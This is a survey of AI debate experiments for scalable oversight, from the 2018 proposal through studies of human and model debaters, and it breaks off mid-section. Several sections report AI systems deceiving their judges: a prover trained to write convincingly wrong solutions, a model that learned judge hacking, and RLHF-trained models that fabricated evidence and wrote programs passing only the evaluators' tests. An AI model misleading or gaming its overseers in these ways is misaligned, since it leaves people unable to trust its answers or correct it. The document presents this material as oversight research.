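# Debate experiments with optimized and deliberately dishonest AI debaters since 2023

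## What debate promises and what experiments before 2023 left untested

Debate is a proposed solution to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than the people responsible for it. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Developers train language models largely on human ratings of their answers, and those ratings lose their value once raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. In a debate, an opponent that gains by exposing mistakes might point out errors the judge would miss. But a skilled debater might also be able to talk a judge into anything. Experiments with language models up to 2022 could not show which would happen, because no model in them was trying hard to win with a falsehood.

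### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and a debater never benefits from letting the opponent's errors pass.

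The game is meant to train models. A model plays against a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play, and is rewarded according to the verdicts. Because people's time is expensive, a second model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the games. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI who had run debates between people, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single debate gives no particular reason to trust its outcome, and that the hope lies in what a model learns from long training to win.

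The promise of debate rests on one assumption, which Irving and colleagues worded as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where this holds, opening with a false answer is a bad strategy because the opponent can expose it, so training should move a model toward true answers. Irving and colleagues treated the assumption as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

Debate can settle a question that is too large for the judge to answer alone, such as how many primes there are up to 100. The correct answer is 25. Suppose that one debater, Alice, says 26, and that the judge can add and can test one small number but has no time to check them all. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Her opponent, Bob, knows that 11 is too high and challenges it. She then claims 6 between 51 and 75 and 5 between 76 and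 100, and Bob challenges the 5. After four more challenges, Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins. Each challenge halves the range, so even an enormous range needs few steps. If Alice had said 25 and divided it truthfully, Bob would have had no error to challenge. The procedure depends on Bob knowing, at every step, which half contains the error.

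Irving and colleagues gave this pattern a mathematical form. Write H for the judge, a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. Alone, H can settle a question q only if the answer is easy to compute. If one AI system supplies a supporting statement x, H can settle any question in the class NP, where every yes answer has a short proof that H can check. The answer is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1. With an opponent, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that there is a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount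 of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Barnes called the second assumption unreasonable for real systems.

The first debate experiment, in 2018, used pictures of handwritten digits because language models were still too weak to debate in words, according to Quanta Magazine. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4 percent accuracy. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The honest debater won on 88.9 percent of the images, even though an image counted as lost if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2 percent when the pixels were random, and the honest debater won on 85.2 percent of the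 images. The liar was strong because it used a search procedure that had full access to the judge and ran 10,000 trial continuations before each move. But it could only choose which true pixels to show, and a debater using language has many more ways to mislead.

### The reading test and the basic measures

Experimenters who run debates in words need questions with known answers that the debaters can work out and the judge cannot. Many studies have taken theirs from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with multiple-choice questions on English passages that average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. People who had read the entire passage wrote the questions, and annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of them. Human accuracy on the test was 93.5 percent, against 55.4 percent for the models tested at the time. Many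 of the passages are science fiction stories, so general knowledge is of little use to a judge. For a debate, experimenters usually keep two of the four options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

The debaters can read the story, while the judge typically sees only the short quotations they choose to reveal. This creates a hidden-text gap, in which the debaters' advantage comes from access to a source. Debate is meant for cases with a capability gap, where the debater reasons better than the judge. AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested that experimenters substitute for this gap by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. The two gaps differ because a verbatim quotation can settle a dispute about a story but rarely settles one about a difficult inference. Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic also pointed out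 in a late 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that if a QuALITY debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can read it and ignore the arguments.

In most of these experiments, the experimenter assigns the debater a side, true or false, and rewards it if the judge accepts that side. To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, which is correct half of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term.

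Two numbers recur in the results. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer, and win rate is how often the judge picks the answer that a given debater defends. In a debate between a correct and an incorrect answer, judge accuracy equals the correct side's win rate. If the judge is right in 80 of 100 debates, the win rate is 80 percent for the correct side and 20 percent for the incorrect side. The difference of 60 percentage points is the truth advantage.

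In consultancy, a more persuasive AI can make the judge less accurate. If a consultant persuades the judge 80 percent of the time when defending the correct answer and 60 percent of the time when defending the wrong one, the judge is right in 80 percent of the former cases and 40 percent of the latter, which averages to 60 percent. If the consultant then becomes persuasive enough to win 90 percent of the time on either side, judge accuracy falls to 50 percent, no better than guessing. In a debate, equal gains in persuasiveness on both sides may cancel out, but only an experiment with persuasive debaters can show whether they do.

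### Human writers who argued for wrong answers

The earliest QuALITY experiment used people as debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the passages and argue for one of two options in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. About half of the assigned options were wrong. The writers earned a $0.10 bonus each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 each time a judge chose an incorrect one, because the researchers expected wrong answers to be harder to defend. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds per question. They saw the passage alone, the passage with the quotations, or the passage with both the quotations and the arguments.

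Quotations helped the judges, but adding arguments did not help them further. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option, accuracy ranged from 62.5 to 70.2 percent with the passage alone, from 72.3 to 74.0 percent with quotations, and from 67.7 to 71.7 percent with quotations and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was at fault, because the writers had composed the two arguments independently, without rebutting each other.

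Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals. Professional writers wrote one for each of the existing arguments, again with a larger bonus for winning with the wrong answer. The researchers kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges chose the correct answer 74.8 percent of the time with only the passage and quotations, 72.8 percent with arguments, and 72.2 percent with arguments and rebuttals. In a second version, judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75 percent sure, which reduced errors whether or not they saw arguments.

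| What the judge had at the second judgment | Incentive to abstain | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and quotations | weak | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passage, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | weak | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Passage and quotations | strong | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Passage, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | strong | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

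None of the differences between reading and not reading the arguments was statistically significant. With 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing doesn't obviously explain the result.

These results count against short written arguments as an aid to reading comprehension. They are weaker evidence about debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, because the judges could search the passage themselves and the writers' main advantage was more time to read. The exchange also ended after one rebuttal, before anything like the narrowing in the prime-number example could happen. However, both studies went further in testing dishonesty than the language-model experiments from the same year, because people were paid to defend false answers and earned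 more when those answers won.

### Models that helped without trying to win

Two studies from 2022 tested whether language models could help people judge difficult material. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. The gain was similar on summaries with deliberate errors, but those were written by people, not models. The critic learned by imitating human critiques, so it was not rewarded for persuading a judge, and no model defended the summary against it. Saunders and colleagues also found that models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw, with no clear trend of this gap closing as models grew. A debater with that weakness could recognise an opponent's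 lie and still fail to refute it.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used an even simpler arrangement. Participants chatted with an Anthropic assistant while answering either specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit. On MMLU they scored 57.2 percent alone and 75.4 percent with the assistant, which by itself reached 65.6 percent at best. On QuALITY the figures were 48.6, 76.8 and 66.9 percent. The averages leave out two of the ten participants, whose unaided scores were higher than the model's. Some participants accepted false claims that the assistant made with confidence. Its developers had trained it to be helpful, and the study did not test a model that was trying to pass off false claims as true.

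### Four conditions for a real test

The objection to the early language-model experiments is scattered across remarks in the 2018 proposal, later papers and talks, some of them by the people who ran the experiments. Together, the remarks amount to four requirements: a debater has to defend a falsehood, its arguments have to be optimized against the judge, it has to be more capable than the judge, and both sides have to debate well enough for the best dishonest strategies to appear.

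For debates between people, Irving and colleagues recommended choosing sides at random "so that one agent is forced to lie", because both players might otherwise be honest out of inclination. This rule was meant for testing. In the game they proposed for training, nobody has to lie, and both debaters may defend the same answer. The test still matters for training, because if an honest player can beat any liar in an experiment, then honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play optimally should learn it. In the 2023 talk, Bowman gave another reason for assigning sides, which is that researchers should not assume a language model will choose the side that the evidence best supports. Even a model told to defend a falsehood may not do so. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that debaters working from a prompt often conceded when they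 had the incorrect answer, even under explicit instructions not to, which makes them a weak test of whether a judge can resist a lie.

That is one reason to demand optimization as well. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that prompting can only approximate debate, and that the full protocol needs a training objective with adversarial incentives for the two sides. Elasky and Nakasako, who later ran their own debate experiments, observed that after large language models arrived, empirical work shifted from training debaters to having finished models argue. Filan and Barnes discussed the underlying worry in an interview. What convinces people and what is valid may coincide when nobody is optimizing for persuasion, but a system trained to convince could discover arguments that are compelling and wrong. Barnes agreed that this was a problem for debate and thought that better rules could fix much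 of it, but was not confident that they would fix all of it. Experiments without optimization pressure, meaning selection or training of arguments for the judge's approval, cannot show whether debaters would discover such arguments or whether better rules would prevent it.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate to align systems that outperform people, so a test of it needs a debater more able than the judge. They had no such systems and used hidden information instead. Barnes described looking for a similar gap with human players: people who knew physics well debated physics problems before judges from an online labour market who did not. The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' study knew specialised facts that the participants lacked, but its basic score on MMLU, 57.2 percent, was the same as theirs. A judge about as capable as the debater can catch errors that a weaker judge would miss,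 so success with such a judge may not carry over to a weaker one.

Good play on both sides is the hardest of the four to verify. Irving and colleagues noted that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They also acknowledged that no practical system will play optimally, and that their case for honest behaviour near the optimum was "far from a solid argument". Barnes concluded that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Equal strength may not be enough. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes obfuscated arguments, which are false but have so many plausible steps that an honest opponent cannot locate the flaw. When honesty wins in an experiment, it may therefore be because honesty has the advantage, or because the dishonest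 side never found its best strategy. Barnes did not expect strong assurance that rules which hold up between people are good enough for training powerful AI systems, but hoped for principled arguments that particular rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies.

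## Making a debater argue for the wrong answer

An experimenter can get an argument for a false answer by assigning that answer to a debater, by training a model to be convincing and wrong, or by rewarding a model for winning approval and watching whether it starts to mislead people. Assigning the answer ensures that a debater defends it, but the debater may defend it poorly, or differently from how a model would if it had settled on the answer by itself.

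### Skilled human debaters with assigned answers

Michael and colleagues used people because they wanted the strongest debaters they could find. They recruited 19 New York University employees, including twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. The same people served as debaters and judges. The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, which most people had answered wrongly when given 45 seconds with the story. The researchers kept only questions that required more than a sentence or two of the story to answer. They assigned the correct answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other.

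The judge could not read the story. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then the judge and the debaters took turns for as long as the judge wished. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations, highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. The judge could ask questions or demand a reply to a particular point, and reported a probability for each answer every round. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both had been submitted.

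A judge who continued the debate t times and ended with probability p on the correct answer scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. Without continuing, a judge scored 0 for certainty in the correct answer, −1 for giving it 50 percent, and below −3 for giving it 10 percent. The penalty for each round discouraged judges from continuing until the debaters had quoted the entire story. Debaters scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for their answer. Participants competed on leaderboards that ranked correct and incorrect debaters separately. In consultancy, the lone expert had twice the space per turn. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human experts, but the judges were always human.

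| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points (p = 0.04). The statistical test treats the sessions as independent, although the same people and stories recur, and the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. Still, the judges' scores also favoured human debate. A judge who entered 50 percent at the start and stopped would have scored −1, better than the average in every setting except human debate. The debates revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, so the judges were not simply reading it piece by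 piece.

Dishonest consultants account for much of the difference. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence without being asked. In 46 percent of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had left important evidence unused, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues inferred that better debaters and better-trained judges would raise accuracy further. But they acknowledged that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that those in their experiment might have missed strong strategies or given up too easily.

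In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from arguments on questions from the same test. Michael and colleagues credited the difference to their longer debates, the judges' interaction with the debaters, and the hidden text. The 2022 writers had at most one rebuttal, so they could make a false claim in their final turn without risk of a reply. In 2023, the judge could always ask for another round, which kept up the pressure not to lie. Judges could also question the debaters about whatever confused them. The 2022 judges could search the passage, so the arguments may have told them little that they could not find by skimming, whereas the 2023 judges had only the arguments to rely on.

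All three explanations are plausible, but Michael and colleagues changed the three features together, along with the participants and the selection of questions, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. If most of the effect came from hiding the text, the result is weaker evidence about cases with a capability gap.

### GPT-4 as an unconvincing liar

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert, possibly because judges could often detect its lies without an opponent's help. In consultancy, judges were right in 87 percent of the sessions in which GPT-4 defended the wrong answer but in only 74 percent of those in which it defended the correct one. The researchers suggested that a clumsy lie, or an argument that accidentally supported the other side, showed judges which side GPT-4 had been given, while an honest consultant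 could never fully dispel the suspicion of lying.

GPT-4 was also a poor opponent. In debates, 35 percent of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent for people. Judges gave it an average of 1.6 on a five-point scale for how well it engaged with the other debater's arguments, and gave people 2.5.

This result quantifies the criticism of the early experiments that GPT-4 argued badly when told to defend a falsehood. Michael and colleagues thought that training for helpfulness and honesty might be partly to blame, and that they might not have worked hard enough on the prompt. They warned against using only models with such training as dishonest debaters in future experiments, because successful dishonest strategies might then first appear in much more capable systems, when honest debaters had never had to learn to counter them.

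They also compared GPT-4 with the human experts to see how a debater's skill affects judges. Judge accuracy was higher with human experts than with GPT-4 in debate (84 versus 78 percent) but lower in consultancy (74 versus 80 percent), which is consistent with an opponent cancelling out persuasive skill. The comparison is suggestive at best, because judge accuracy in GPT-4 debates did not differ significantly from accuracy in human debate or human consultancy, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* provides stronger evidence that judges become more accurate when model debaters are selected for persuasiveness.

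### A prover trained to be convincingly wrong

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at deceiving than a prompt can. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a prover model at OpenAI to write step-by-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A smaller verifier model scored each solution for how likely it was to be correct. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. Both models saw the entire problem, so the prover's advantage came from greater capability, not from access to hidden text.

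For each problem, a random draw told the prover to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover's task was to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and the sneaky prover's was to write incorrect ones that it would accept. To compute the reward, the researchers took a batch of solutions to one problem, written in one role, and subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. Call the result V′. Let c be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not, and let h be 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. The reward is then

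R = (2c − 1)(2h − 1)V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

The product of the two brackets is +1 when the solution suits the prover's role and −1 when it does not. A sneaky prover is therefore rewarded for wrong solutions and penalized for correct ones when the verifier scores them above average. Any solution that scores at or below the average receives −1, so correctness affects the reward only above that threshold.

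In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then held the verifier fixed and trained the prover against it until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models went back to their starting weights for the next round. Only the pool of solutions changed, so each new verifier trained on the previous provers' deceptive solutions.

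The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps per round to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues checked this by training separate attackers only to deceive, using three different rewards. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the compute, two of the three kept succeeding until round four. Training became unstable when the verifier was even smaller. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

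The deceptions also became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were sound apart from a single local flaw, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. When human contractors checked sneaky solutions under a time limit, their accuracy fell from round to round but stayed fairly high. Kirchner and colleagues said this pilot had design flaws, so it is weak evidence that lies trained to fool a small model also fool people. In another test, contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training went on.

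Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, the sneaky prover was much more capable than its judge, and its arguments were optimized against that judge. But it had no opponent. The verifier read one solution at a time, a setup Kirchner and colleagues likened to consultancy. The method also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell when to reward the sneaky prover for being wrong.

A second version of the reward gave the prover the verifier's score when its solution was right or wrong as its role required, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but was slow to learn to make them convincing, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the provers had developed different writing styles in the two roles, which let the verifier recognise the role without learning to recognise errors. A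 judge trained on debates with assigned sides could likewise learn to recognise the style of an assigned liar. Its accuracy in those debates would then be weak evidence that it could catch a liar with a different style.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with no assigned role, rewarding it only with the verifier's score, regardless of whether its answers were right or wrong. After enough training, fewer than 20 percent of its solutions were correct. It had learned to exploit the verifier's errors because doing so earned a higher score than solving the problems. Debate researchers call this judge hacking. Verifiers from later rounds generally resisted it for longer.

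### Misleading answers that nobody assigned

The judge in that last experiment was a small model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training models on human ratings, usually through a reward model that predicts those ratings. Wen and colleagues wanted to observe misleading output that emerges in ordinary training, rather than deception that researchers induce on purpose with special prompts, data or rewards.

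In one of their tasks, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers started from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, small even for its time, and first trained it to imitate answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiment. They then trained it with one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare different models' answers. The other task was programming. In a pilot, evaluators had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests.

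The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could look at the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
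|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The evaluators did not put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which indicates that the reward caused the problem, not the training method.

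Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. One fabricated passage of economic statistics persuaded an evaluator that the wrong answer was right. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

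Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector for induced deception would catch this. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3 percent on a measure where chance is 50 percent. A similar probe did little better than chance on the RLHF model's programs. Success against a model assigned to deceive may therefore not carry over to deception that arises in training.

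The probe may have failed because there was no deliberate deception to detect. Wen and colleagues showed that the model misled people, but not that it internally represented its answers as false. A small model that has learned which arguments win approval may be no better than its evaluators at telling which answers are true. The study also had no opposing debater, so it does not show whether one with access to the story would have exposed the invented statistics.

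### Debaters that argue against their own view

Debate rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so it matters whether a debater believes what it argues. A model that believes the false answer it has been assigned is not lying, and may argue as well as its honest opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate disbelief from falsehood by using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) for a view on each of 300 questions, several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

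Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64 percent. When both debaters wrote at the same time, o3 was rated +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. o3 won 61 percent of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80 percent of those against Gemini. Carro and colleagues then rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its own view and debates in which it argued against that view. All four models were more persuasive when defending their own view, both in debate and in consultancy.

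If belief causes this advantage, experiments that assign sides favor the honest debater whenever the debaters know the right answer. A model that had come to believe a falsehood, or had trained at length in defending things it did not believe, might not have this disadvantage when arguing for the wrong answer. But Carro and colleagues' design does not isolate belief as the cause. On average, the judge chose the same position in 84.5 percent of its verdicts on a given question, even though the debaters changed and swapped sides. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge's prior views played a substantial part, but they did not measure those views. Many of the questions have a conventional answer, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, and on these a debater that argues for its own view is probably also arguing for the judge's. Separating the effect of the debater's belief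 from that of the judge's would require two models with opposite beliefs to defend the same position.

However, when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues speculated that lying takes more elaborate work, as it does in people, though they doubted how far the comparison holds. A researcher who checks only how well the dishonest arguments are written could therefore miss a handicap in persuading the judge.

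The order of speaking also mattered. In some debates the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, and so had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if order had no effect. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini, five of the six, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. Always letting the honest debater speak second could make this advantage look like a benefit of arguing for the truth. Michael and colleagues guarded against this error by assigning answers to the two positions at random.

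### Should a consultant choose its own side?

Carro and colleagues also let models choose which position to defend. The models often abandoned their own view when the prompt described a judge likely to hold the opposite one, but rarely did so without such a description. They tended to pick the side that seemed more likely to persuade the judge. Researchers already disagreed about whether this is a danger or something overseers could use, as part of an argument about what debate experiments should compare debate with.

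In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) objected that standard consultancy makes the single expert artificially weak, because half of the time the consultant has to defend an answer it would not choose. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses a side, and developers train it to be as convincing as possible. After training, they accept its choice as the answer. If the consultant can accurately predict how convincing the best argument for each answer will be, it will choose the correct answer whenever that answer has the more convincing argument. This holds even if the consultant is scheming, because that choice earns the higher reward.

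The consultant described earlier persuades the judge 80 percent of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 60 percent of the time when arguing for an incorrect one, so the judge is right only 60 percent of the time under random assignment. If those chances are the same on every question and the consultant can choose which answer to defend, it gets the most reward by always defending the correct one, and an overseer who accepts its choice is always right. Assigning the answer deprives the overseer of the information in that choice.

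Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate as well. Judges' verdicts are partly random, and if the randomness is large compared with the advantage of the truth, a single debate is close to a coin toss. A consultant that cannot predict the randomness does best by choosing the side that is more convincing on average. Assigning sides also discourages real reasoning. If only a long calculation can settle a question, a debater with an assigned side risks finding that the result contradicts it, whereas a consultant can calculate first and then choose a side. Roger gave open consultancy a 70 percent chance of beating both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY if researchers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning.

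Michael and colleagues described their version of consultancy as "a worst-case variant" of RLHF. They wanted to bring out dishonesty that ordinary training might produce only occasionally, and to find out whether judges could cope with it. In a reply to Roger, Julian Michael, the study's first author, defended assigning right and wrong answers equally often. He argued that if a model is right 90 percent of the time, a judge who always defers to it scores 90 percent without supervising anything, and the experiment can no longer measure what the format contributes. Michael agreed that nobody should use random assignment to answer real questions. But he argued that a model trained through debate would also learn to choose the answer it could best defend, so open consultancy should be compared with debate in which the model has the same choice. Roger accepted random assignment for testing how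 well debate works, but not as the best alternative to debate for getting answers from an untrusted expert.

Akbir Khan, lead author of the study of persuasive debaters, made a more basic objection. Roger's argument depends on the truth being more convincing, and Khan saw no reason to expect that when a judge hears only one side. A consultant could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either, whereas in a debate the judge compares the two proofs. If the false answer is easier to defend, a scheming consultant that can choose its side will always pick it, while random assignment makes it argue for the truth half the time. Roger concedes in his post that random assignment does better in such cases, but adds that someone who knew a question was of this kind should not consult the AI about it. An overseer will rarely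 know that in advance, which is a good reason to test the worst case even if no one would deploy it.

In the comments on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger proposed an experiment to settle the matter. Some consultants in that 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, chose their own side. In Roger's experiment, researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it learned to argue for answers it thought were wrong. A stricter version would add a small reward for being wrong, to check that any honesty was not just luck.

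Wen and colleagues' experiment on QuALITY, published later that year, comes close to the basic version. Their model chose its own answer and was trained for approval, and it became more convincing but not noticeably more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues' prover without a role did worse, and most of its solutions were wrong by the end. Both results are evidence against relying on the model to choose its own side when the judge is easy to fool. They don't disprove Roger's argument, because it assumes a consultant that knows the right answer and has a good idea of what will convince the judge, and a model with 7 billion parameters may have had neither.

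## Selecting the most persuasive arguments with best-of-N sampling

The model that Wen and colleagues trained for approval misled its readers, but it had no opponent to object. Testing debate under similar pressure requires optimizing both debaters' arguments. The easiest way to do this is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N candidate arguments, a scoring model estimates how well each would persuade the judge, and the highest-scoring argument enters the debate. Increasing N increases the optimization pressure.

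Khan, Hughes and colleagues applied this method to both sides of a debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, while judges who heard a single consultant became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

### How the selection works

In each round, a debater with N = 16 wrote 16 arguments, with the model's randomness turned up so they would differ. The scoring model was GPT-4-Turbo, which also judged most of the debates. Like the judge, it could not read the story. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so the researchers used a stock reply in place of the opponent's next argument: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The scoring model then gave the letter of the better answer, and each argument's score was the probability the model assigned to the debater's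 own letter. In one example, two arguments for the same answer scored 99.98 and 95.4 percent. The procedure never uses the correct answer, so it would also work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Some debaters used critique-and-refinement, alone or together with best-of-N. A critic model that could read the story wrote several critiques of a draft argument, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater used it to rewrite the argument. A debater that combined the methods picked its best draft, got critiques of it, wrote several revisions and picked the best revision. Critique-and-refinement made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N increased persuasiveness more with the same number of model calls. Debaters with the wrong answer also conceded more often after a critique, because the critic sometimes raised a problem they could not fix.

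### The debates and the quote tool

The debates ran for three rounds on hard QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. The two debaters received nearly identical instructions that didn't reveal which answer was correct. Khan and colleagues advised against telling a model that it is defending a wrong answer, because models trained to be honest then tend to give up.

Debaters could write up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300, so transcripts of both kinds had at most 900 words. Without such limits, model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Model judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, so they judged every debate twice, once with the answers in each order.

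A quote tool compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked exact matches as verified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. A dishonest debater could still quote selectively or misinterpret a passage, but could not pass off an invented quotation as verified. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results depend on this tool, because without it a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

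They also tested how much the tool mattered. GPT-4-Turbo was a less accurate judge when it saw the arguments without quotations, and a much more accurate one when it saw only the quotations. Prose helped the dishonest side even when its opponent could reply. The 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues had hinted at the same thing.

### Ratings for the honest and the dishonest side

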